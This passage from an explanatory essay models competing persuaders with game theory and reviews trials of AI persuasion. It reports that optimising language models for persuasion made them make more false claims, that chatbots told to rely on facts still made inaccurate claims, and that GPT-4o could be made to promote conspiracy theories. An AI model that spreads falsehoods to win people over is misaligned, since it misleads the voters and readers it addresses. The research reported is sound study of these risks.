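The result moved by only about 0.08, but the efforts didn't cancel completely. The result ended 0.12 from the first annotator's ideal and 0.28 from the second's, instead of 0.20 from each. The final labels were also extreme, although both annotators had moderate views. The simulation shows that a standard learning rule can behave much like an averaging listener, but it doesn't show that real annotators would play this game.

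### Pretended opinions on a network

Members of an audience also influence one another, and some of them may be persuaders themselves. Jalan and Papachristou (2025), in *Opinion Dynamics with Multiple Adversaries*, start from the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which people always give some weight to their starting opinion, and let any group of users pretend to have a different one. Everyone then averages as usual. A strategic user i picks the pretended opinion that minimises

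(1 − α_i)·Σ w_ij·(z_i − z_j)² + α_i·(z_i − s_i)²

Here z_i is the opinion she ends up expressing, s_i is what she really believes, w_ij is the strength of her link to neighbour j, and α_i is the weight on her own belief. She wants her neighbours to agree with her, and she wants the opinion she expresses to stay close to what she really believes.

Since the cost is quadratic, setting its slope to zero gives one linear equation for each strategic user. These equations form the linear system T·x = y, where x lists the pretended opinions, T depends on the network and the weights α, and y also depends on people's real opinions. Every Nash equilibrium is a solution of this system, and none are mixed.

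The following figures are for two linked users whose true opinions are 0 and 1, with w = 1 and α = 0.5. Jalan and Papachristou give a general solution for this two-user case, but the printed version contains sign errors, so these figures come from solving the equations again.

| Who pretends | Expressed opinions | Average | Cost to user 1 | Cost to user 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.33 and 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
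| User 1 | 0.20 and 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.100 | 0.160 |
| Both | 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.156 | 0.156 |

User 1 gains by pretending to hold a different belief if user 2 is honest. When both pretend, they claim to believe −0.25 and 1.25. The average returns to 0.50, but the gap between their claims is 50% larger than when both are honest, and both are worse off.

Jalan and Papachristou computed equilibria on three real networks: 548 Twitter users discussing the 2013 Delhi elections, 556 Reddit users and 1,490 American political blogs. They measured polarisation by the squared distances of people's opinions from the average, and disagreement by the squared differences between linked users' opinions. Strategic users could raise both significantly. Even when only the best-connected 1% were strategic (about 15 blogs or 5 Twitter users), outcomes changed by several orders of magnitude. The effects mostly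 shrank as people gave more weight to their own beliefs.

They also compared the opinions that strategic users expressed in equilibrium with those they would have expressed if they had been honest. Half of the users in each network were strategic in this test. On Reddit, the honest opinions accounted for 78% or 94% of the variation in the manipulated ones, depending on α. On Twitter they accounted for less than 25%, so an observer of that network could learn little about what the strategic users really thought.

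Adding strategic users sometimes reduced disagreement, which Jalan and Papachristou attribute to counterbalancing. For example, if one user has dragged a group away from its neighbours, another can bring it back by pulling the opposite way. The total cost to all users can rise or fall as more of them become strategic.

Jalan and Papachristou used real Twitter and Reddit networks and estimated users' opinions from the wording of their posts, but they calculated the manipulation from a model of strategic users rather than observing it. The model sets no upper or lower limit on the opinions users can pretend to hold, which helps explain how so few users can have such a large effect. The paper's upper bound on total cost is also loose. In the two-user example, manipulation multiplies the cost by 1.41, while the bound allows a factor of up to 54.

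Cancellation could also make manipulation harder to detect. Jalan and Papachristou propose that a platform infer users' starting opinions from their expressed opinions, then test whether the average starting opinion differs from its historical value. They report low error rates on their data. But the two users above pretend to hold opinions of −0.25 and 1.25, which have the same average as their real opinions, so this test would miss them.

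### What rivals spend to stay level

So far, exaggeration has cost the persuaders nothing. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2009), in *Persuasion as a Contest*, treat advertising, lawsuits and election campaigns as contests in which each side spends money on evidence and arguments. In the simplest version, known as a Tullock contest, a persuader's share of the prize equals its share of the total spending. If the prize is worth V and the rivals spend R_A and R_B, A's payoff is

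V·R_A / (R_A + R_B) − R_A

An extra pound is worth spending until V·R_B / (R_A + R_B)² falls to 1. For two equal rivals, this happens when each spends V/4.

Suppose two shops compete for customers worth £100,000 in profit. Each spends £25,000 on persuasion, they split the customers equally, and each keeps £25,000. If neither had spent anything and they had still split the customers equally, each would have kept £50,000. But a truce is hard to maintain. If both agreed to spend only £10,000, a shop that secretly raised its spending to about £21,600 would keep about £46,800 instead of £40,000.

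In this example, half the prize is lost, and more rivals lose more of it. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) gives the lost share for N equal rivals as

(1/γ)·(N − 1)/N

where γ describes how quickly costs rise with effort. When costs rise in proportion to effort (γ = 1), ten rivals lose 90% of the prize. When costs rise with the square of effort (γ = 2), two rivals lose a quarter of it, and even a very large number lose no more than half.

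The persuaders' gains also depend on how strongly the audience responds to slightly better persuasion, and a strong response can leave both with no gain. In *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021), shares depend on spending raised to a power τ, so a small lead in spending wins a larger share when τ is higher. Two rivals each keep V·(1/2 − τ/4), which is V/4 when τ = 1 and zero when τ = 2.

The calculation assumes that the prize is fixed and that the spending has no other effect. If the shops' messages bring in new customers, or tell people which case fits their watch, some of the money isn't wasted. Skaperdas and Vaidya point out that even the side arguing for the truth has to spend money to find evidence.

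In their model, the audience's choice depends on spending, the truth and the audience's own biases. Suppose A's evidence is better, so that each pound it spends counts double. Both shops then spend about £22,200, and A wins two-thirds of the customers. But the result is the same if A's case is no better and its AI system produces messages at half the cost. Market shares alone therefore can't show whether A won more customers because it had a better case or because its messages were cheaper to produce.

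### Whether the audience would discount the exaggeration

A serious objection to the averaging models is that a rational audience would correct for exaggeration, though it can do so only if it knows each source's bias.

If A rates a product at 1 and B rates it at 5, a shopper who knows that A subtracts 1 and B adds 3 can work out that the true rating is 2. If A subtracts 3 and B adds 1, the true rating is 4. A shopper who knows only that A and B are biased in opposite directions can't tell these cases apart, and averaging the two ratings gives 3, which is wrong in both.

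A listener who knows each source's bias may still not recover the whole truth. *Competition in Costly Talk* (2021) studies two equally informed sources with opposed interests, who can misreport at a cost that rises with the size of the lie. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (Sanesi and Vaccari, 2026) compares this situation with one where the listener hears from only one source.

Suppose a shopper hears from only one source, a shop, and should buy its product only if the quality is above 0. Every quality from −2 to 2 is equally likely. The shop gains quality + 1 from a sale, and lying reduces its payoff by the square of the gap between its claim and the truth. In the shop's best equilibrium, it claims 0.39 for every quality between −0.39 and 0.39. The shopper knows this and correctly discounts the claim to an average quality of 0, which is just enough for her to buy. But she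 still buys products with qualities between −0.39 and 0, which she should have refused. If the penalty for lying were four times as large, the range would shrink to about 0.22 on either side of 0.

In Sanesi and Vaccari's model, adding a source with the opposite bias can expose the first source's lies, but the new source may also lie. Both sources report truthfully when the right decision is clear, and sometimes misreport when it is close. When the two sources are mirror images, the audience does better with both than with one, if the same rule selects the equilibrium in each case. More generally, the second source helps if it loses enough by lying. A very sceptical audience can get almost all the information from a single source, and may then do worse with two.

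Skaperdas and Vaidya defend the opposite assumption, that audiences judge evidence without asking who produced it or why. They consider this closest to the truth for judges and juries, and a reasonable approximation elsewhere. They cite psychological research and public relations practice, but don't test the assumption themselves. Real audiences probably fall between the two assumptions. For example, a voter expects candidates to present their records favorably, but has no way of knowing how far an AI system has tailored the message to her.

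### When the efforts don't cancel

Unequal budgets are the simplest reason for cancellation to fail. If persuaders A and B in Wu and colleagues' game again have targets of 2 and 4, but A's larger budget gives it three-quarters of the weight, honest messages would leave the listener at 2.5. In equilibrium, B sends a message of 6 and A sends one of only about 0.67, which leaves the listener at 2. The richer persuader gets exactly the outcome it wants and exaggerates less than its rival.

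Unequal costs can also drive a persuader out. According to *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (2026), a contestant in a three-way Tullock contest does best to spend nothing if the ratio of its cost per unit of effort to the value it places on winning exceeds the sum of the other two contestants' ratios. If three campaigns value a seat equally and pay £1, £1 and £2.50 for equally persuasive messages, the third stays out and no one makes its case to voters.

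Reach affects the outcome even when budgets and costs are equal. Suppose A can message everyone, B can message only half of them, and each listener averages the messages she hears. A's target is 2, B's is 4, and both can personalise their messages. A exaggerates only to the people B also reaches. It tells them 0, B tells them 6, and they end at 3. A tells everyone else 2, and they end at 2. The overall average is 2.5, compared with 3 if B had reached everyone.

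If A and B each reach a different half of the audience, one half ends at 2 and the other at 4. The average is 3, the same as if everyone had heard both sides. A pollster who looked only at the average would see no effect, even though an audience that might have agreed on 3 is now divided. Whether persuaders reach the same people depends on how they divide their budgets across the audience, which the next section covers. Later experiments test how people respond when they hear both sides.

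## Which people each measure leads a system to target

A persuader with a limited budget has to choose whom to contact, and the best choice depends on how its owner measures success. In this invented example, campaign A has 100 messages to send to an audience made up of three groups of 100 people. Opinions run from −1 to 1, and anyone above 0 votes for A. The last three columns show what happens if A sends one message to each person in a given group and none to the others.

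| Group | Opinion now | Change per message | Chance of sharing | Rise in average opinion | Votes gained | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents | −0.8 | +0.3 | 5% | 0.10 | 0 | 5 |
| Near-undecided | −0.1 | +0.2 | 10% | 0.07 | 100 | 10 |
| Supporters | +0.5 | +0.05 | 40% | 0.02 | 0 | 40 |

If A scores its system on average opinion, the system should message the opponents, because they move furthest. This wins no votes, since the opponents end at −0.5, still below zero. A system scored on votes should message the near-undecided people, who move from −0.1 to 0.1. A system scored on shares should message the supporters, who were going to vote for A anyway. The shop's systems earlier got credit for sales in a similar way, by messaging regular customers.

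The number of messages a system can send also affects whom it should target. With 400 messages, a vote-counting system could win over the near-undecided people and then the opponents, who take three messages each to persuade. With only 100, it should not target the opponents.

### A rival that wants the same voters

Suppose campaign B gets the vote of anyone below 0. It also has 100 messages, and each one moves a near-undecided person by 0.2 in the other direction. If A sends one message to each near-undecided person, B's best response is to do the same, which keeps all 100 votes. Even if two messages could win over one of A's supporters, B would gain at most 50 votes by targeting them and would lose 100. All 200 messages therefore go to the same 100 people, whose opinions end where they started, and the other 200 people receive no messages.

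If B instead scores its system on shares, the system messages the people at −0.8, who are B's own supporters and the most likely to share what it sends. The two campaigns' systems then message few of the same people. B might record 40 shares, but A wins all the near-undecided people and the election, by 200 votes to 100.

When both campaigns count votes, sending everyone one message isn't stable. If A knows that B will do this, A can win 50 near-undecided people by sending each of them two messages. B would then do better to send two messages to each of those 50 and none to the rest, so A would switch to the rest. A can win at least 50 votes against any plan it knows B will use, because winning a person takes one more message than B sent her, which averages two messages per person. But if B knows A's plan, it can match every message and lose nobody. No pair of fixed plans is therefore an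 equilibrium.

This is a version of the *Colonel Blotto* game, in which two commanders divide their troops among battlefields and the side with more troops on a battlefield wins it. Here each near-undecided person is a battlefield, and B wins any ties. In equilibrium, each campaign randomly chooses a third of the people to receive no messages, a third to receive one and a third to receive two. A sends more messages than B to about a third of the people, so it wins about 33 votes.

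Neither campaign can do better against the other's random plan. One message from A wins a person a third of the time, two win her two-thirds of the time and three always win her, so A gets a third of a vote per message however it divides them. Each of B's first two messages to a person likewise raises its chance of keeping her by a third. A's records might show that its system messaged one voter twice and ignored an identical voter next door, which could be mistaken for a fault. The system varies its messages at random because a predictable pattern would lose votes.

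Persuaders of unequal strength may also have to choose their targets at random. *Online and Offline Dynamic Influence Maximization Games Over Social Networks* (Bastopcu, Etesami and Başar, 2023) describes an earlier model in which two opposing persuaders can each influence one member of a network. When one has more impact than the other, the only equilibrium is mixed, probably because the stronger persuader gains by choosing the same person as the weaker one and overriding its message, while the weaker one gains by choosing someone else.

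### Influence, room to move and resistance

Targeting supporters for their shares would make more sense if the shares reached near-undecided people. If each of the 40 shares reached two such people and worked as well as a direct message, A would gain 80 votes. Network models account for this indirect influence by weighting each person by how much her opinion affects everyone else's.

In Bastopcu and colleagues' own model, several persuaders divide their budgets among the members of a network. Suppose a persuader already has a share x_i of person i's support, between 0 and 1. If it spends b_i on her and its rivals spend r_i, its share becomes

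(x_i + b_i) / (1 + b_i + r_i)

People then repeatedly average their opinions with their contacts', and the persuader's reward is its total support at the end. Person i's weight, ρ_i, is her contribution to that total. A persuader with no rivals should spend

b_i = √(ρ_i·(1 − x_i) / θ) − 1

on each person, or nothing if this is negative. It chooses θ so that the spending adds up to its budget, subject to a limit on how much it can spend on one person. The following example has a budget of 1.

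| Person | Weight | Existing support | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular supporter | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| Sceptic | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.61 |
| Mild supporter | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.07 |

The sceptic gets almost twice as much as the popular supporter, who has three times her influence but little room to move.

A rival's spending changes the calculation in two ways. It increases the support that the persuader could win back, but it also makes each unit of the persuader's own spending less effective. If the rival starts with a share y_i of person i's support and spends r_i on her, the best response is

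b_i = √(ρ_i·(y_i + r_i) / θ) − 1 − r_i

Suppose ρ_i/θ is 8 and the rival starts with half of her support. The persuader should spend 1 on her if the rival spends nothing, 1.5 if the rival spends 1.5, and 1 again if the rival spends 4. Once the rival spends more than about 6.5, the persuader should spend its money on other people instead.

People also differ in how easily they change their minds. Chitiva and Venel (2024), in *Continuous Social Networks*, model two lobbies that want to move a very large population to 1 and −1. If they spend s_1 and s_2 on a person whose opinion is f and whose resistance to influence is s_0, her new opinion can be

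(s_1 − s_2 + s_0·f) / (s_1 + s_2 + s_0)

The people who are easiest to sway need little money, so a lobby should spend more on people who are somewhat harder to sway. With one set of values for the other terms, a lobby without a rival should spend 0.75 on a person with a resistance of 0.25, 1 on a person with a resistance of 1, and nothing on a person with a resistance of 4. A rival's spending in effect makes a person more resistant and more hostile to the first lobby. If the rival spends 1 on a neutral person with a resistance of 1, the first lobby should treat her as someone with a resistance of 2 and an opinion of −0.5.

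Chitiva and Venel also let each lobby care more about some people's opinions than others'. An advertiser might care mostly about likely buyers, and a campaign about likely voters. Lobbies with different priorities still target the same people if everyone gives the same weights to the same members of the network. The population then agrees after one round of averaging, so both lobbies want to influence whoever the others listen to. Much the same holds for patient lobbies if everyone gives at least some weight to everyone else. Real audiences are rarely so well mixed, but these results suggest that differences between measures matter less where opinions converge quickly.

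### The shape of the network

Tumu, Vasile and colleagues (2025), in *Multiagent Social Influence*, study persuaders that keep influencing people while they talk to one another, rather than only at the start. They simulated 100 networks of 100 people and ranked each person by *eigenvector centrality*, which is high for people whose contacts are themselves central. Their algorithm gave most of the budget to roughly the top tenth and scored 0.50 on their measure of success. Dividing the budget in proportion to centrality scored lower, at 0.42.

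In one simple test network, where one person was connected to everybody else, the best plan spent the whole budget on her. Another test network had a group of five and a group of three, linked only through one person in the middle. The persuader spent most of its budget on the larger group, the rest on the member of the smaller group who knew the person in the middle, and nothing on the person in the middle herself.

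Because the rivals in these experiments spent their budgets at random, the results are best responses to random spending and don't show where several persuaders would settle if each chose its targets carefully. If they all chose the same well-connected person, for instance, their efforts might largely cancel. For the two-player case, Tumu and colleagues cite Bayiz and colleagues' *The Effect of Network Topology on the Equilibria of Influence-Opinion Games* (2025), in which an attacker and a defender pass messages through the network in the same way.

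### Why the best targets are hard to find

A persuader that can divide its budget as finely as it likes can calculate its spending from a formula. The problem is harder if it has to recruit whole people. For example, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten influencers out of 1,000. In Boyd, Fraiman and colleagues' *Targeting Influence in a Harmonic Opinion Model* (2024), the recruits never change their minds, and each other person's opinion settles at the average of their contacts' opinions. Boyd and colleagues prove that finding the best recruits, or even getting arbitrarily close to the best result, is *NP-hard*, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

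A *greedy* method gives a reasonable answer much faster. It picks the person who would add the most support, then the person who would add the most once the first is recruited, and so on. It avoids picking a popular person whose contacts already agree, because it counts only the support that each new recruit would add.

Boyd and colleagues show that the greedy method always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible result. The guarantee depends on diminishing returns, meaning a recruit never adds more to a large team than to a smaller team within it. If the persuader is choosing ten people, each greedy choice closes at least a tenth of the remaining gap to the best result. After ten choices, at most 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the original gap is left, and for larger teams this limit rises towards 1/e, or about 37%. The method often does better than the guarantee.

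The guarantee applies when the measure is total opinion, but it can fail when the measure is votes. Suppose a voter's opinion is the average of three friends' opinions, and none of them supports A. Recruiting one friend moves her to 1/3, which is below the halfway point needed to win her vote. Recruiting a second moves her to 2/3, which wins it. The second recruit adds more than the first, so returns aren't diminishing, and a greedy system might never start recruiting her friends.

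### When there is only one equilibrium

The difference between total opinion and votes also affects what happens when persuaders compete. Bastopcu and colleagues prove that their game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, with no need for random choices, if all the persuaders know everyone's opinions, the timing of the campaigns and one another's budgets. The proof relies on three properties:

- The more a persuader spends on a person, the less it gains from each extra unit.
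- Extra spending by rivals does less and less damage to it.
- Total support is fixed, so one persuader's gain is always another's loss.

Two persuaders reach the equilibrium by taking turns to choose best responses. With three or more, taking turns may never settle, but their average spending gets close to an equilibrium if they all use no-regret algorithms. Chitiva and Venel's conditions guarantee only that at least one equilibrium exists.

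The Colonel Blotto example lacks the first property, because A's first message to a person may achieve nothing and its second may win her vote. This problem is less extreme in real campaigns, which usually know only the probability that someone will vote for them. If each message raises that probability less than the one before, a fixed plan may work well enough.

### Keeping the public close to an even split

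The persuaders discussed so far all want as much support as they can get, but a government that needs only a majority may not. Kunievsky's *Polarization by Design* (2025) models a ruling elite that needs half the public to support whichever of two policies it currently wants. The elite may want the other policy later, and large changes in public support cost disproportionately more than small ones.

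Suppose 65% of the public supports policy X and 35% supports policy Y. The elite gains 1 whenever it gets the policy it wants, and changing support by a fraction d costs 25d². It wants X this year, so it already has its majority, but there is a 50% chance that it will want Y next year. (The numbers are invented, and future costs count as much as present ones.)

If the elite does nothing now, raising support for Y from 35% to 50% next year would cost 0.56, so its expected cost is 0.28. If it spends 0.06 now to raise support to 40%, the remaining increase would cost 0.25, and the elite's total expected cost falls to 0.19. The elite therefore does better by promoting a policy it currently opposes. If persuasion cost four times as much, moving the public from 35% to 50% would cost more than the policy was worth, and the elite would not try to change opinion.

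Kunievsky proves that a single elite never moves the public away from an even split, and that when persuasion becomes cheaper, the elite moves the public towards one at least as quickly as before. He uses "maximum polarisation" to mean an even split, which is narrower than the everyday meaning because people on the two sides needn't dislike each other or hold extreme views.

A second elite can reverse the result. With the same costs and the same public, an elite without a rival would raise support for Y from 35% to 40%. Suppose instead that a rival that always wants the opposite policy will take power next year. The rival values getting its way at 1, so it would be willing to shift public support by up to 20 percentage points. The first elite therefore does best to reduce support for Y to 30%, where the rival would no longer gain from overturning the majority. Kunievsky calls this a "semi-lock"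 position.

As persuasion gets cheaper, the semi-lock position at first moves further from a 50-50 split. If costs fall from 25d² to 9d², the first elite has to reduce support for Y to about 17% to deter its rival. Below 4d², the rival could afford to overturn even unanimous support, so no position deters it. In Kunievsky's simulations over a long period, high costs can preserve large majorities, but low costs bring the public to a 50-50 split even when there are two elites.

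In this model, only the elite in power can persuade anyone, so the rivals take turns instead of campaigning at the same time. The model also tracks only the share of the public on each side, not which people an elite would target. If some people were easier to persuade to switch sides than others, as in the three-group example, an elite would presumably start with them.

### What the evidence shows

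There is little direct evidence that deployed systems change their targets in these ways. The network studies rely on proofs and on calculations on illustrative or simulated networks, and Kunievsky's results are entirely theoretical. Advertising platforms do show different messages to different people, as in Schwartz's landscaping example, but this doesn't show what would happen if an owner changed the success measure. A better test would randomly assign copies of one system to maximise votes, shares or average opinion, and compare which people they contacted.

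Trials of personalisation mostly test the choice of what to say to each person, rather than whom to contact. Their results are mixed. Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting*, used earlier tests of political advertisements to choose which one to show each person. When all the advertisements concerned the same policy, this targeting was on average at least 70% more persuasive than the alternatives tested. But the advantage appeared mainly on one of two issues, and using more than one personal characteristic didn't increase it.

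Tailoring by a language model has also had mixed results. In *Evaluating the Persuasive Influence of Political Microtargeting with Large Language Models* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts had GPT-4 write political messages for more than 8,000 people. The messages were persuasive, but tailoring them to the reader's characteristics made them no more persuasive overall. Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, found a larger effect from tailoring in live debates. GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters when it had basic personal information about its opponent, but wasn't clearly more persuasive without it. Debate may give a system more opportunities to use personal information than a single message does.

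Even a large gain from personalisation may matter less than choosing the right people. If campaign A made its messages to opponents 70% more persuasive, each opponent would move by 0.51 instead of 0.3 and end at −0.29, so A wouldn't gain any votes. If A sent the same 100 messages to the near-undecided people without personalising them, it would gain 100 votes, provided B didn't respond.

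## What experiments on people show about accuracy and opposing messages

Each view of competition makes an assumption about how people respond to persuasion. The first assumes that listeners can tell good information from bad, and the third assumes that opposing messages offset each other in the same listener's mind. Large trials of AI persuasion have produced much clearer results on accuracy than on whether opposing messages offset each other.

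### Accuracy falls as persuasion improves

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults chat with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Each person rated a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference between these people's final ratings and those of a control group who had no such conversation.

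The researchers then had another language model check 466,769 of the factual claims. Its ratings correlated strongly (0.84) with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but several of the changes that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

| Change | Persuasive effect (points) | Share of claims that were accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
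| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Reward model added to Llama | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Llama fine-tuned on persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not clear) | +4.89 |
| Largest Llama told to use fabricated information | −0.73 (not clear) | −2.51 |

The reward model is the closest of these to a persuader optimised for its own measure of success. The researchers trained it on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion. At each turn, Llama wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

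By contrast, fine-tuning Llama to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made it more accurate but not clearly more persuasive. Training on successful persuasion therefore doesn't always make a model less accurate. El and Zou's rejection fine-tuning also trained models to imitate winning messages, but most of the measured harms increased.

### Why more facts can mean more falsehoods

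The most effective of eight prompts was an instruction for the models to concentrate on facts and evidence. It moved opinion by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for an instruction only to be as persuasive as possible. However, it also lowered the newer GPT-4o's accuracy from 78% to 62%.

Under this prompt, GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the others. At 62% accuracy, 25 claims include about 15 true and 10 false, while at 78%, 10 claims include about 8 true and 2 false. The listener therefore hears about twice as many true claims and more than four times as many false ones.

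Across the prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. A system scored on opinion change gets credit for every claim the listener believes, whether or not it is true. It may also run out of well-supported claims about an issue and have to use weaker ones. This would explain how factual argument can drive persuasion while optimisation lowers accuracy, although the trial didn't test this directly.

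Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence that the falsehoods were a by-product of this process and not the reason it worked. Telling Llama to fabricate information didn't make it more persuasive, and conditions with more false claims weren't more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. But the fabrication test was weak because the instruction lowered accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points, so it provides little evidence about the effect of more extensive fabrication.

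If the falsehoods are a by-product, a persuader might lose fairly little influence by removing them. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would move opinion by 15.9 points, using 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. If each claim adds 0.30 points, removing the roughly 7 inaccurate ones would reduce the effect by about 2 points. This estimate is rough because the 0.30 is a correlation. In a close election, a campaign might still not give up 2 points voluntarily.

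### AI compared with expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations, most of them on ten British policy questions. The human persuaders included the top performers from an online persuasion tournament, professional charity canvassers, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition.

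| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see how it would have responded in their place. Coaching narrowed the gap but did not close it.

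The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it no longer did better than the coached debaters.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. Both figures are based on averages from a small number of groups, and the researchers didn't vary the number of claims on its own, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

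Participants could hardly tell when a persuader was inaccurate. The correlation between the share of false claims and the feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up was only 0.05. This is a more worrying result for the view that competition informs people, because listeners can't penalise a persuader for false claims they don't notice. Some AI systems were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

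The AI also raised more real money than the canvassers did. After talking to an AI system, people gave Save the Children about 21p more of a £1 bonus than a control group did. The canvassers, whose firm had spent years raising money for the charity, increased donations by about 7p.

### Removing the facts

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested how much evidence matters by removing it. A language model argued against a conspiracy theory with Americans who believed it, and participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. In the first of two experiments, the researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

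| Version of the conversation | Fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform instead of persuade | 11.6 |
| Shorter replies | 13.8 |
| Presented to participants as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI told not to use evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last change clearly weakened the effect. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points, so the other changes may have had smaller effects.

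The version with shorter replies contained about a third fewer claims than the standard version but was at least as effective, which fits poorly with the idea that persuasion depends mainly on the number of claims. The task may explain this result, because the model had each believer's own reasons and could answer them directly. In the second experiment, a single message written for the believer reduced belief by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for a full conversation and 1.4 for a chat about something unrelated.

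In both experiments, the AI argued for the side that the evidence supported, so the results show that evidence persuades people, but not that true evidence persuades them better than false evidence. In another experiment, Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o argue for and against conspiracy theories (*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, 2026). It raised belief in the theories about as well as it lowered it, but became much worse at promoting them when the researchers told it to use only accurate information. Truth seems to have a much larger advantage when persuaders have to stick to it.

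### Trials in which each voter met one side

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested AI persuasion during election campaigns in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025). According to a press summary, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), they recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election and randomly assigned each one to a chatbot that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them.

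News accounts differ on which chatbot had the larger effect. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. The Doctor Will See You Now, a health website, gives the same figure and adds that the pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris voters by 1.51 points. But Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* says Harris voters moved almost four points towards Trump. The first two accounts are more likely to be right, since The Star's *Studies* (2025), an AFP report, also gives a shift of almost four points towards Harris.

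The researchers ran similar experiments in Canada and Poland in 2025 and found larger effects than in the United States. News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* reports shifts of up to 10 points among opposition supporters in Canada and Poland. About one person in ten there reported a change in voting intention, compared with one in 25 in the United States. Around a third of the American effect remained after a month.

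Nature Asia reports that chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, although the researchers had told every chatbot to rely on facts. Checking individual claims wouldn't catch every misleading argument, because accurate claims can still mislead by omission, as David Rand, a senior author on both this study and the 2025 British trial, notes in a release on AIhub.

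Each participant talked to only one candidate's chatbot. Suppose that half of all voters support each candidate, and that everyone talks only to the opposing candidate's chatbot. If the figures of 3.9 and 1.51 are right, average opinion would move about 1.2 points towards Harris, and the gap between the two groups would shrink by about 5.4 points. The two effects would partly cancel in the average, but no voter would have heard one chatbot answer the other, and someone who heard both might react quite differently.

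### When people hear both sides

In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), the political scientists Chong and Druckman tested how people respond to competing *frames*, which are messages that emphasise different considerations on the same issue. The experiments covered opinions about managing urban growth and about an extremist group's right to hold a rally. Competition changed the frames' influence but didn't eliminate it, and a frame's quality mattered more than how often people heard it.

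In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman found that competing messages usually neutralised each other when people received them together. When days or weeks separated the messages, most people gave more weight to the latest one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. People who had thought carefully about the first message tended to stay with it.

AI persuasion also wears off. In the 2025 British trial, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. Suppose A's system moves a voter 10 points toward A, and 4 of those points remain a month later, when B's equally persuasive system moves her 10 points toward B. If the effects add up, she is now 6 points closer to B than when she started. Both campaigns would then want to be the last to talk to her. Neither could rely on an early lead, since Hackenburg and colleagues found in the 2026 trial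 that AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months.

Opposing messages can leave people misinformed even when their effects on opinion cancel out. If two campaigns both used the newer GPT-4o with the information prompt, a voter who talked to both systems would hear roughly 19 false claims, compared with roughly 4 under the other prompts. Her overall opinion might be the same in both cases, unless the rivals corrected each other.

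The experiment in which GPT-4o promoted conspiracy theories suggests that a correction can work. A second AI conversation with the same people, which argued against the theory, reversed the beliefs that the first had created. But the correction came last, which Chong and Druckman's results suggest is an advantage, and the evidence supported its claims.

A rival can also attack the persuader instead of its arguments. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less persuasive in talking people out of economic misconceptions when they thought it was politically biased. By contrast, Costello and colleagues found no clear difference when they told people that the AI would try to change their minds. For a campaign, calling the other side's system biased may take less effort than answering 25 claims, and it works against accurate systems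 too.

### Debates with a right answer

In research on AI debate, two systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. Optimising the debaters for persuasiveness also made judges better at choosing the right answer.

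This seems to conflict with the British trial, where optimising for persuasion lowered accuracy. But Khan and colleagues' debates had two safeguards that ordinary political persuasion usually lacks. Each debater faced an opponent who had read the same story, and the judges could see which quotations from it were genuine.

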